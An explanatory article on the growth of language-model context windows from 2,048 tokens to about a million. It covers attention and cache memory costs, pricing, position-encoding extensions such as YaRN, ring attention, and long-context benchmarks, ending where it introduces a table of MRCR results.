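# The growth of context windows in language models, from 2,000 tokens to a million

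## What a context window is and how it grew

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can work with at once, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the answer in progress. Text outside the window can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. In 2020, the window of OpenAI's GPT-3 held about 1,500 English words. By 2024, Google offered a model that could hold more than a million, and the limit has changed little since.

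### Tokens

Developers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a single character or a whole word such as "cat", and long words break into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for Gemini models, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A good rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token, which makes a million tokens about 750,000 words. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes ten tokens per line of computer code, so a million tokens hold about 100,000 lines. Models also take in sound and pictures as tokens. Google Cloud counts 25 tokens for each second of audio in its live voice service, so a million tokens hold about eleven hours of speech.

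Input and output usually share one context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the user can fill at most 922,000, leaving 128,000 for the answer. A conversation uses more of the window as it goes on, because the software resends the earlier turns with each new message. Google Cloud's live service charges at every turn for all the tokens accumulated so far. Ten turns of 1,000 tokens each come to 55,000 billed tokens, although the finished transcript has only 10,000.

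In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave about 63,000 tokens of source code to a small model with a nominal million-token window and asked it to describe the whole codebase. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. The program running the model on his Mac had a default window of 2,048 tokens and had dropped the rest of the input. When he raised the setting to 80,000, the machine ran short of memory and he had to stop it.

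### Attention and the key-value cache

A longer window needs so much memory because of how these models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose central step is attention. In this step, the model compares each token with the earlier ones and draws information from those that matter. For every token it computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this position, the key represents what the token offers to later positions, and the value is the information itself.

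To process token $i$, the model multiplies its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to and including $i$. It turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. In "Maria filled the kettle because she wanted tea", the query at "she" might match the key at "Maria" strongly, and the average would consist mostly of the value at "Maria". A model repeats this operation in many parallel units, called heads, and in dozens of successive layers. Training determines which patterns each head responds to.

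The formula works for text of any length, but training and computation limit it in practice. A model trained only on short inputs tends to fail at positions beyond their length, and longer inputs require more computation.

A model generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. No token attends to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. For each new token, it adds one key and one value for each key-value head in each layer, and reads the keys and values already in the cache.

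### What length costs

In each head of each layer, the model compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. That is about 2.1 million for GPT-3's 2,048 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens. A text about 490 times as long therefore needs about 240,000 times as many comparisons.

This overstates the rise in total computation, because attention is only part of the work. A model also multiplies every token by its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and that part grows only in proportion to length. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because its design is public. Putting one token through its 70 billion weights takes roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations, however long the text. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for each token already in the window, so it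 exceeds the rest of the computation once the window holds about 53,000 tokens. In a 2,048-token prompt, attention makes up about 2% of the computation. A million-token prompt is far longer than this model accepts, but by the same arithmetic attention would make up 90%, and the whole prompt would take about 5,000 times as much computation as the short one, or ten times as much per token.

Memory grows in a straight line, but from a high base. The size of the key-value cache is

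bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. That gives 327,680 bytes, a third of a megabyte for a token of about four characters. At the model's full window of 128K tokens the cache takes 43 GB. At a million tokens it would take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB of the weights themselves and over four times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the time. The weights can serve many users at once, whereas each conversation needs a cache of its own.

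Stated hardware requirements are in line with this. In January 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released two open models with million-token windows. Willison quoted the memory they need at full length as at least 120 GB for the 7-billion-weight model and 320 GB for the 14-billion-weight one. The formula gives 57 GB and 197 GB for the caches, the weights add about 15 GB and 30 GB, and the rest is presumably working memory. Long prompts are also slow to process. Willison cited a test by Awni Hannun, who ran a compressed copy of the smaller model on an Apple M2 Ultra chip. The model took 350 seconds to process a 120,000-token prompt before it began answering at 31 tokens a second.

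### From 2,048 tokens to ten million

Growth was slow at first. GPT-4 arrived in 2023, three years after GPT-3, with a window of 8,000 tokens, or 32,000 in a larger version. Anthropic extended its window to 100,000 tokens and then 200,000 later that year. The largest jump came in February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. The input limit rose from 30,720 tokens in its predecessor to 128,000 in general release and a million in a limited preview, and Google had tested the model in research at 10 million.

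The table separates the context windows available to users from lengths that developers only tested or announced. The sizes for GPT-4, the Claude 2 models, GPT-4 Turbo and the two-million-token Gemini are in Epoch AI's data. Willison recorded the other releases from February 2024 on as they happened, except for Magic's. Magic's figure comes from the company's announcement.

| Date | Model | Window open to users (tokens) | Tested or announced only (tokens) |
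|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,000 and 32,000 | |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), preview | 128,000 | |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 128,000; 1 million in limited preview | 10 million |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | over 1 million |
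| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2 million | |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini (Magic, a coding start-up) | | 100 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million, by Meta's claim | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1,047,576 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 1 million, in beta | |

The change was abrupt for people building products. Steven Johnson, who helped develop Google's research assistant NotebookLM, recalled in November 2024 that the window held about 1,500 words when the team started in the summer of 2022. Two years later it held 1.5 million.

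The Claude rows suggest that expense, rather than technique, sometimes limited the context windows companies offered. Anthropic stated in March 2024 that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, and that it might open this to selected customers. It put a million-token window into public beta 17 months later, on a newer model. Willison noted that customers still needed to have bought at least $400 of credits to use it, and that input cost double for any prompt above 200,000 tokens.

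### How fast, and until when

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. Its researchers took 123 models, kept those whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time.

Epoch's central figure probably somewhat overstates how fast the record grew. Its data begin in May 2023, so the first ten models automatically count among the ten longest, including two with windows of only 4,000 tokens and three with 8,000. These short windows lower the early end of the trend line and make it steeper. In the same data, the record grew about 14-fold a year, from 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to Llama 4 Scout's 10 million in April 2025. That rate is still within Epoch's interval, but it depends on a few large jumps and on accepting Meta's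 claim of 10 million.

The more important limitation is that the model table ends in June 2025. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year, they would have become more than a hundred times longer by November 2026. Instead, flagship models clustered around a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same 1,050,000-token window as GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of about a million tokens, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

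Google has reduced the context window of its Pro models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Pro both had windows of two million tokens in Epoch's data. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 with one million, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives the same figure for its successor.

### Competition over output and price

Output limits grew while input limits stayed the same. Gemini 1.0 Pro could write at most 2,048 tokens at a time and the first Gemini 1.5 Pro 8,192. Gemini 3 Pro had a limit of 64,000, and Gemini 4 can write up to 1,048,576, which is 512 times the limit of Gemini 1.0 Pro. The prompt, the model's intermediate reasoning and the answer all share one window, so only a user with a very short prompt could approach that length. Such answers also take so long to generate that they can fail midway. Since 13 November 2026, Google Cloud has charged for the retrievable part of any answer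 above 32,000 tokens even when the request times out. The output limit is 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's Astra models and for Anthropic's current models, up from 32,000 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Prices for long inputs have changed more unevenly. For a time, providers usually added a surcharge for long prompts. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 per million input tokens for prompts up to 128,000 tokens and $7 for longer ones. Anthropic adopted similar pricing in August 2025, charging $3 per million for prompts up to 200,000 tokens and $6 for longer ones. On 13 March 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had dropped the surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now lists a single rate for each of Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but only a starting price for Haiku 5.5.

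OpenAI has kept its surcharge for long prompts. A request to GPT-6 Astra with more than 272,000 input tokens is billed at twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens. TrustList gives the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra, where going one token over the threshold raises a prompt's input cost from $2.18 to $4.35. OpenAI applies the same multiples to its cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

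Google's pricing is less clear. It still doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. For the Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud lists one rate at any length but keeps a general footnote on long-context rates above 200,000 tokens. The footnote is most likely left over from the older models. If so, a request with a 10,000-token answer costs the following at early December 2026 prices.

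| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost with 200,000 tokens of input | Cost with 900,000 tokens of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.00 | $7.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40; $16 / $60 above 272,000 | $2.00 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $1.00 | $3.80 |

A flat price per token is odd because, by the arithmetic for Llama, a token in a million-token prompt takes about ten times the computation of a token in a short one. Either the newer models use forms of attention that need less computation, or revenue from the many short requests covers part of the cost of the few long ones. Anthropic does not publish the design of its models, so outsiders cannot tell which.

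The steepest discounts are for text that the provider has already processed. A provider that keeps the key-value cache between requests can answer a second question about the same documents without repeating most of the computation. When Google introduced this for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, it halved the price of cached input but charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour of storage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate. At Anthropic's rates, the first question about a 900,000-token archive costs at least $7.20 in input, and a follow-up while the cache lasts costs $0.18 plus the price of the new text.

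## How windows were lengthened

To reach a million tokens, developers changed how models encode position, so that the models would work beyond their original training length, and split the attention computation across many chips. Newer designs also reduce the computation and memory used per token.

### Position as rotation

The basic attention formula does not depend on the positions of earlier tokens. Without some signal of position, a layer would draw the same information from "Tom called Maria" as from "Maria called Tom". In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE), the signal that most models now use.

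RoPE divides the $d$ numbers of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position $m$ it rotates the arrow of pair $i$ by the angle $m\theta_i$, where $\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$ and $b$ is a constant known as the base. The product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then

$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} A_i \cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_i + \phi_i\big)$$

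The strengths $A_i$ and offsets $\phi_i$ depend only on the content of the two tokens. Position enters only through the distance $m-n$, so RoPE treats two tokens ten places apart the same way at the start of a text as at the end.

The smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, has $d = 128$, for example, and so 64 pairs, with a base of 10,000 and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Over the training length, the fastest pair turns 326 times, so training covers every angle it can take, but the 23 slowest pairs don't complete a turn. In a text of 32,768 tokens, 16 times the training length, those 23 pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

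The loss of accuracy is sudden and severe. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that LLaMA's perplexity jumped from about 7 to more than 1,000 when they doubled the input to 4,096 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token; a value of 7 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7 tokens. They attribute the jump to the attention score between two tokens being a sum of waves, which can cancel out over one range of distances but may not beyond it. When they fitted such a sum to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048, the curve exceeded 8,000 beyond that distance. A single very large score can then take nearly all the attention weight. This would explain why the model fails on a question at position 3,000 even when the answer is only 100 tokens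 back, at position 2,900.

### Stretching a trained model

Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation, which divides every position number by a fixed factor. With a factor of 16, position 32,000 becomes position 2,000, and the whole text falls within the range seen in training. The drawback is that neighbouring tokens become hard to tell apart, because the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions now turns less than 4 degrees from one token to the next, down from 57.

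A model needs some further training after interpolation. Chen and colleagues trained the extended models for 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens for the 32,768-token version, on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. Perplexity on books fell from the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to 6.77 at the full 32,768. On mathematics papers it improved up to 16,384 tokens and worsened at 32,768. The team also hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the model to retrieve it. After 200 training steps, the model could retrieve the number from anywhere in the 32,768 tokens, though the test required only two successes in ten attempts. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of training on longer texts had extended this range only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

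Extending the window reduced performance on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the 32,768-token model scored 64.7%, down from 76.1%. Extending the window only to 8,192 tokens lowered the score by 3 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may require close attention to word order, which crowding would damage.

NTK-aware scaling, a method first posted on Reddit in 2023, avoids most of the crowding by raising the base and leaving the position numbers unchanged. (The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn.) *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) gives the new base as $b' = b \cdot s^{d/(d-2)}$ for a factor $s$. In the example, the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns exactly 16 times more slowly, and the others fall in between. But some of the slow pairs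 do not slow down enough. The fastest of the 23 covered 0.89 of a turn in training, and with the new base it makes more than two turns over 32,768 tokens. Developers therefore have to set the factor higher than the extension they want and find the best value by trial and error.

YaRN, the method Peng and colleagues developed, sorts the pairs by the number of turns they make within the training length:

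- The 17 pairs that make more than 32 turns stay as they are. They tell nearby tokens apart, and training has covered all their angles.
- The 23 pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor of 16, as in position interpolation.
- The 24 pairs in between get a blend. One that makes 10 turns, for instance, would keep about a third of its speed.

The thresholds of 1 and 32 come from experiments on LLaMA models, and Peng and colleagues advise tuning them for other model families. YaRN also adjusts the "temperature" of attention, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. To lengthen the window by a factor of 16, it multiplies every score by about 1.6, because attention otherwise tends to spread more thinly over a longer text.

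Peng and colleagues compared the methods on the same extension, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, using ten long mathematical documents. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | 2,048 tokens, no further training | 32,768 tokens, no further training | 2,048 tokens, after 400 steps | 32,768 tokens, after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
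| NTK-aware scaling | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| YaRN without the temperature change | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

The temperature change makes a large difference to a model with no further training, but almost none after 400 steps. The table probably makes position interpolation look worse than it is, since Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with larger batches. When Peng and colleagues doubled the window of Llama 2, interpolation with 1,000 steps and YaRN with 400 scored almost the same, at 3.34 and 3.35.

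YaRN's main advantage is that it needs less training. Peng and colleagues report that it uses 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. Extending LLaMA to 32,768 tokens took them 128 chip-hours on A100s, compared with 640 chip-hours for Chen and colleagues' 16,384-token version. They also extended Llama 2 to 128K tokens in 384 chip-hours, using no training text longer than 64K. Performance on short tasks still fell somewhat. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the extended LLaMA's score dropped from 35.7% to 30.0%. With position interpolation, it dropped to 25.9%, barely above guessing.

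### Training on longer texts

With more computing power, developers could extend models by training them on long texts in stages, usually with a larger base. Meta's Code Llama raised the base to a million. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*, published a full method for reaching a million tokens. They started from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained it on books of increasing length, using the same Google hardware for every stage. They call the resulting family the Large World Model.

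| Training length (tokens) | RoPE base | Tokens of training text | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 1 million | 4.8 billion | 8 |
| 128K | 10 million | 12 billion | 45 |
| 256K | 10 million | 12 billion | 83 |
| 512K | 25 million | 3 billion | 47 |
| 1M | 50 million | 1.8 billion | 58 |

The whole extension took about ten days. Extending the window in stages saves computation because the model learns most of what it needs on shorter texts, where each token is faster to process. A token in the last stage took about 19 times as long as one in the first.

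Training on books alone does not teach a model to answer questions about a long document, and example conversations of this kind are scarce, so Liu and colleagues made their own. They cut books into pieces of 1,000 tokens, had a short-context model write a question and answer about each, then joined the pieces and put the questions at the end. A version trained only on ordinary chat found a hidden item 31% of the time. Making long-document questions 30% of the mix raised this to 96% but lowered the conversation score from 5.8 to 4.6.

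The Chinese company DeepSeek also trained its 2026 models in stages. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training began with texts of 4K tokens and moved on to 16K, 64K and finally a million. The design relies less on position than LLaMA's does because it applies RoPE to only 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key, so distance does not affect the rest of the comparison.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertises a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. Most of the model's layers use RoPE, but some layers in between have no position encoding, according to a passage from Meta quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). These layers have no angles that could fall outside the trained range. They can still pick up some information about order, because each token attends only to earlier ones and the RoPE layers pass information on. Meta also adjusts the attention temperature during inference,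 much as YaRN does.

Scout's longest training texts were apparently 256K tokens, though the source for this figure, the online reference site AgentWiki, is not a strong one. If that is right, Scout's advertised window of 10 million tokens is about 39 times as long as its longest training text. The window depends on Scout's position design working far beyond the lengths it was trained on, whereas the Large World Model and DeepSeek V4 were trained at the full length of their million-token windows.

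### Ring attention

Training on texts of a million tokens also requires a lot of memory. The full table of attention scores for one head would have a trillion entries, but methods such as FlashAttention had already removed the need to store it by computing attention one block at a time. Each layer must still store its output for every token, because the next layer needs all of it, and for a long enough text these outputs alone exceed the memory of a chip.

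Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, divided the text itself among the chips. With a million tokens and 32 chips, each chip gets about 32,000 tokens, and attention proceeds as follows:

1. Each chip computes the queries, keys and values for its own block of tokens.
2. It computes attention between its queries and the keys and values it currently holds. At the same time it sends a copy of those keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives another block from the chip before it.
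3. It repeats step 2 with each block that arrives. The queries stay where they are, and after 32 rounds every block of queries has met every block of keys and values.

The difficulty is that the attention weights must add up to one over the whole text, and no chip ever holds the whole text. For each query, the chip therefore keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far, $M$; the sum of the exponentials, $S$; and the weighted sum of the values, $A$. When a block arrives with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the chip updates them:

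$$M' = \max(M, \max_j s_j)$$

$$S' = S\,e^{M-M'} + \sum_j e^{s_j-M'}, \qquad A' = A\,e^{M-M'} + \sum_j e^{s_j-M'}\,v_j$$

The factor $e^{M-M'}$ puts the old totals on the same scale as the new ones. After the last round, $A/S$ equals the output of ordinary attention, apart from rounding, regardless of the order in which the blocks arrived.

The transfers need not add any time either. The time to compute attention between two blocks grows with the square of the block length, while the time to send a block grows in proportion to its length. If the blocks are long enough, each one arrives before the chip has finished with the one before it. By the paper's calculation, blocks of about 1,000 tokens are long enough for A100 chips with fast NVLink connections, and blocks of about 24,500 for chips on slower InfiniBand.

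Each chip needs memory for six blocks per layer: its queries, the current keys and values, the incoming keys and values, and the output. The memory needed does not depend on the length of the whole text, so doubling the number of chips doubles the length of text they can hold. The computation still grows with the square of the length, so if a developer doubles both the text and the number of chips, each chip goes through twice as many rounds.

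In the paper's formula, the compute needed to train on a fixed amount of text is proportional to $6h + s$, where $h$ is the width of the model and $s$ is the length of each sequence. Going from 32K to a million tokens should therefore multiply the compute per token by 18.7 for a 7-billion-weight LLaMA, which has a width of 4,096. The hours recorded for the Large World Model give a factor of 19.

On 32 A100 GPUs, ring attention raised the longest sequence that a 7-billion-weight model could train on from 128,000 tokens to about 4 million. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel mention sequences beyond 100 million tokens, but the longest in their table of results is about 16 million, for a 3-billion-weight model on a large cluster of Google chips. These figures show what fits in memory. Their cloud budget limited the fine-tuning of an actual language model to 512K tokens. A few months later, the Large World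 Model used the technique to reach a million tokens. Even running that model at full length required a cluster of Google AI chips, a TPU v4-128, although its 7 billion weights would fit on one chip.

### Smaller caches and less work

Ring attention makes long inputs possible, but they still require a lot of memory and computation. To reduce either, developers have to store less for each token or compare fewer tokens.

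The most common way to save memory is to share keys and values among heads. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads in each layer but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of eight query heads uses the same keys and values. With 64 key-value heads, its cache would take 2.6 terabytes at a million tokens instead of 328 GB. Sharing gives the heads in a group fewer ways to differ, and it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

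A local attention layer looks back only a fixed distance, so its cache and the computation per token stop growing once the text exceeds that distance. Older information can reach a token only by passing from layer to layer. With DeepSeek's local span of 128 tokens, it could travel at most about 5,500 tokens through the 43 layers of the smaller V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the practical reach is much shorter than the theoretical one. Models with local layers therefore also need some form of global attention.

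DeepSeek V4 combines local attention with two kinds of global attention, which alternate between layers. The first kind merges every 4 tokens into a single cache entry, using a weighted average with learned weights, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small scoring unit, the indexer, scores each entry's relevance to the current token, and the model then attends to only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. The second kind merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and attends to all of them. In both kinds of layer, each token also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

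*DeepSeek-V4* estimates the savings at a million tokens compared with the company's previous model, V3.2, which already used selective attention. V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation for each new token and 10% of the cache, although it puts each token through more weights. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a conventional design with 8 key-value heads, as in Llama 3.1 70B. At that ratio, Llama's 328 GB cache would shrink to less than 7 GB. Storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the cache, and merging tokens shrinks it much further.

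The indexer still has to rate every entry, so some of the work grows with length. V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, reduces this work too. In the second half of the model, one indexer scans the whole text and later ones search only a shortlist of, for example, 16,384 positions. Some layers also reuse the cache of an earlier layer, and the global cache stores each number in about 4 bits. This cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. Going from 4K to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The model also runs most of the prompt through only half of its layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. Designs like this make a flat price per token for long prompts much less surprising.

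All of these methods discard something. A merged entry loses detail about individual tokens, which matters most for exact wording, names and numbers. If the indexer misses a relevant passage, the layer cannot use it. Layers that share a cache cannot each store what would suit them best. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that using a single selection for the whole network limits performance, so some of the model's layers make a new selection from the shared cache. DeepSeek also kept the local cache at 8 bits because it proved sensitive to rounding.

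It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's results how much these methods reduce a model's ability overall. V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash with about a quarter of the cache, but it also has nearly twice as many weights, not counting a separate lookup memory, and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those changes could hide a loss of ability from compression.

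## How well models use long inputs

A model can accept a long input and still use it poorly. Given a 1,000-page contract, for example, it may miss the termination date on page 480, or it may find the date but fail to notice that a clause on page 90 contradicts one on page 700. Researchers therefore test separately whether a model can find a specific detail in a long text and whether it can reason over the whole text.

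Researchers often summarise the results of long-input tests as an effective context, the longest input on which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated task. The figure depends heavily on the task, so one model can have an effective context of several hundred thousand tokens on an easy test and a few thousand on a hard one.

### The first needle tests

The developer Greg Kamradt popularised the needle test in November 2023 with *Needle In A Haystack*. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and repeated this with many text lengths and sentence positions. GPT-4 Turbo, with its window of 128,000 tokens, became unreliable above about 73,000, mostly when the sentence was in the first half of the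 text but not at the very start.

Claude 2.1 did much worse. Anthropic replied in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023) that the model could find the sentence but tended not to answer from a single remark unrelated to the surrounding text. When Anthropic's staff made Claude's reply begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and changed nothing else, the score rose from 27% to 98%. The original test had therefore measured both whether the model could find the sentence and whether it would answer from it.

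A few months later, the test had become too easy. In *Gemini 1.5* (2024), Google's Gemini Team reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found a single needle more than 99% of the time in texts of up to 10 million tokens. But when the team hid 100 needles in a million tokens and asked for all of them, the model returned somewhat more than 60%.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues had already found a weakness at much shorter lengths. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. Only one passage contained the answer. The others, chosen by a search program, were on related subjects. The researchers then changed only the position of the answer passage in the list. With 20 passages, the input was only about 4,000 tokens long.

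| Place of the answer among 20 passages | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was higher when the passage containing the answer came near the start or end of the input than when it came in the middle. When that passage was 10th or 15th of 20, the model did worse than with no passages, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied much less with position and was always above its no-passage score.

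Another task in the same study required no understanding. The input was a list of up to 300 pairs of random character strings, and the model was given one string and had to return its partner. The Claude models were almost perfect, but several others again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Reading order.** Since tokens attend only to earlier ones, a model that gets the question last has processed every passage without knowing what to look for. Putting the question before the data as well as after it made performance on the random strings nearly perfect. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had scored as low as 45.6% on 300 pairs, it removed the errors altogether. On the Wikipedia questions it made little difference.
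- **Training to follow instructions.** Instructions usually come at the start of a prompt, so this training might teach a model to favour the start. But MPT-30B, an open model, had a U-shaped curve both before and after such training.
- **Size.** The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the input. The 13-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions favoured both ends.

None of these explains the whole effect. Position encoding may contribute too, since RoPE tends to favour nearby tokens. In practice, the effect limited the benefit of adding more text. When the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained only about 1.5 percentage points and Claude 1.3 about one, although the longer list was more likely to contain the answer.

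### Why finding one needle proves little

Kamradt's needle is easy to find. It shares the phrase "best thing to do in San Francisco" with the question, so attention can match the two almost word for word. It also looks out of place among essays about start-ups, and nothing else in the text resembles it. The model then only has to repeat what it finds.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia made the task harder in *RULER*, a set of 13 tests. Some add decoy needles or ask for several needles at once, and others ask for the most frequent words in the whole text. Others require the model to follow a chain, such as listing every variable equal to 12345 when one line sets X1 to 12345, a distant line sets X2 equal to X1, and so on. They tested 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and used the score of a small Llama 2 model at 4,000 tokens as the pass mark. Only about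 half passed at 32,000 tokens.

*NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, removed the wording shared between the question and the needle, the sentence the model has to find. In a typical example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the sentence by matching words, so it has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window.

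### Effective context in 2025

Epoch AI summarized each model's performance as the input length at which its accuracy falls to 80%. Its researchers combined two tests. Fiction.liveBench has questions about the events of a story, and in the version of MRCR they used, the model must find one of two similar passages in a long conversation. For each test, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crossed 80%. They then averaged the two lengths.

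By this measure, Llama 4 Scout, which had the largest advertised window, had an effective context of 464 tokens, or about one page. GPT-4.1 had an effective context of 2,434 tokens, out of a window of a million. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached about 126,000 tokens with a window of only 200,000. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, about 877,000 tokens. Nine months earlier, the best result was 6,855 tokens, from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

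These lengths are rough. A model that scores just under 80% even on short texts gets a very low figure, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets much worse as the text grows. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date 25 March in their names scored 122,505 and 13,643 tokens, though they were apparently the same model. Fiction.liveBench also stops at 192,000 tokens, so the 877,000 figure is based partly on extrapolating well beyond the data.

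The task matters even more. When the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick out one of eight similar passages instead of one of two, it scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

### Eight needles

That harder setting became the standard retrieval test of 2026. MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user requests and receives many short pieces of writing. Eight identical requests, say for a poem about tapirs, are scattered among requests for other poems and pieces about other animals. The conversation ends with an instruction to reproduce one of the eight. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Searching for the word "tapir" would find all eight poems, so the model has to use their order to identify the right one.

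OpenAI and Google each have their own version of the test, so a model's score on one can't be used to rank it on the other. In the table, OpenAI's shorter inputs are 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and its longest are 512,000 to a million. Google's shorter inputs are 128,000 tokens and its longest are a million.

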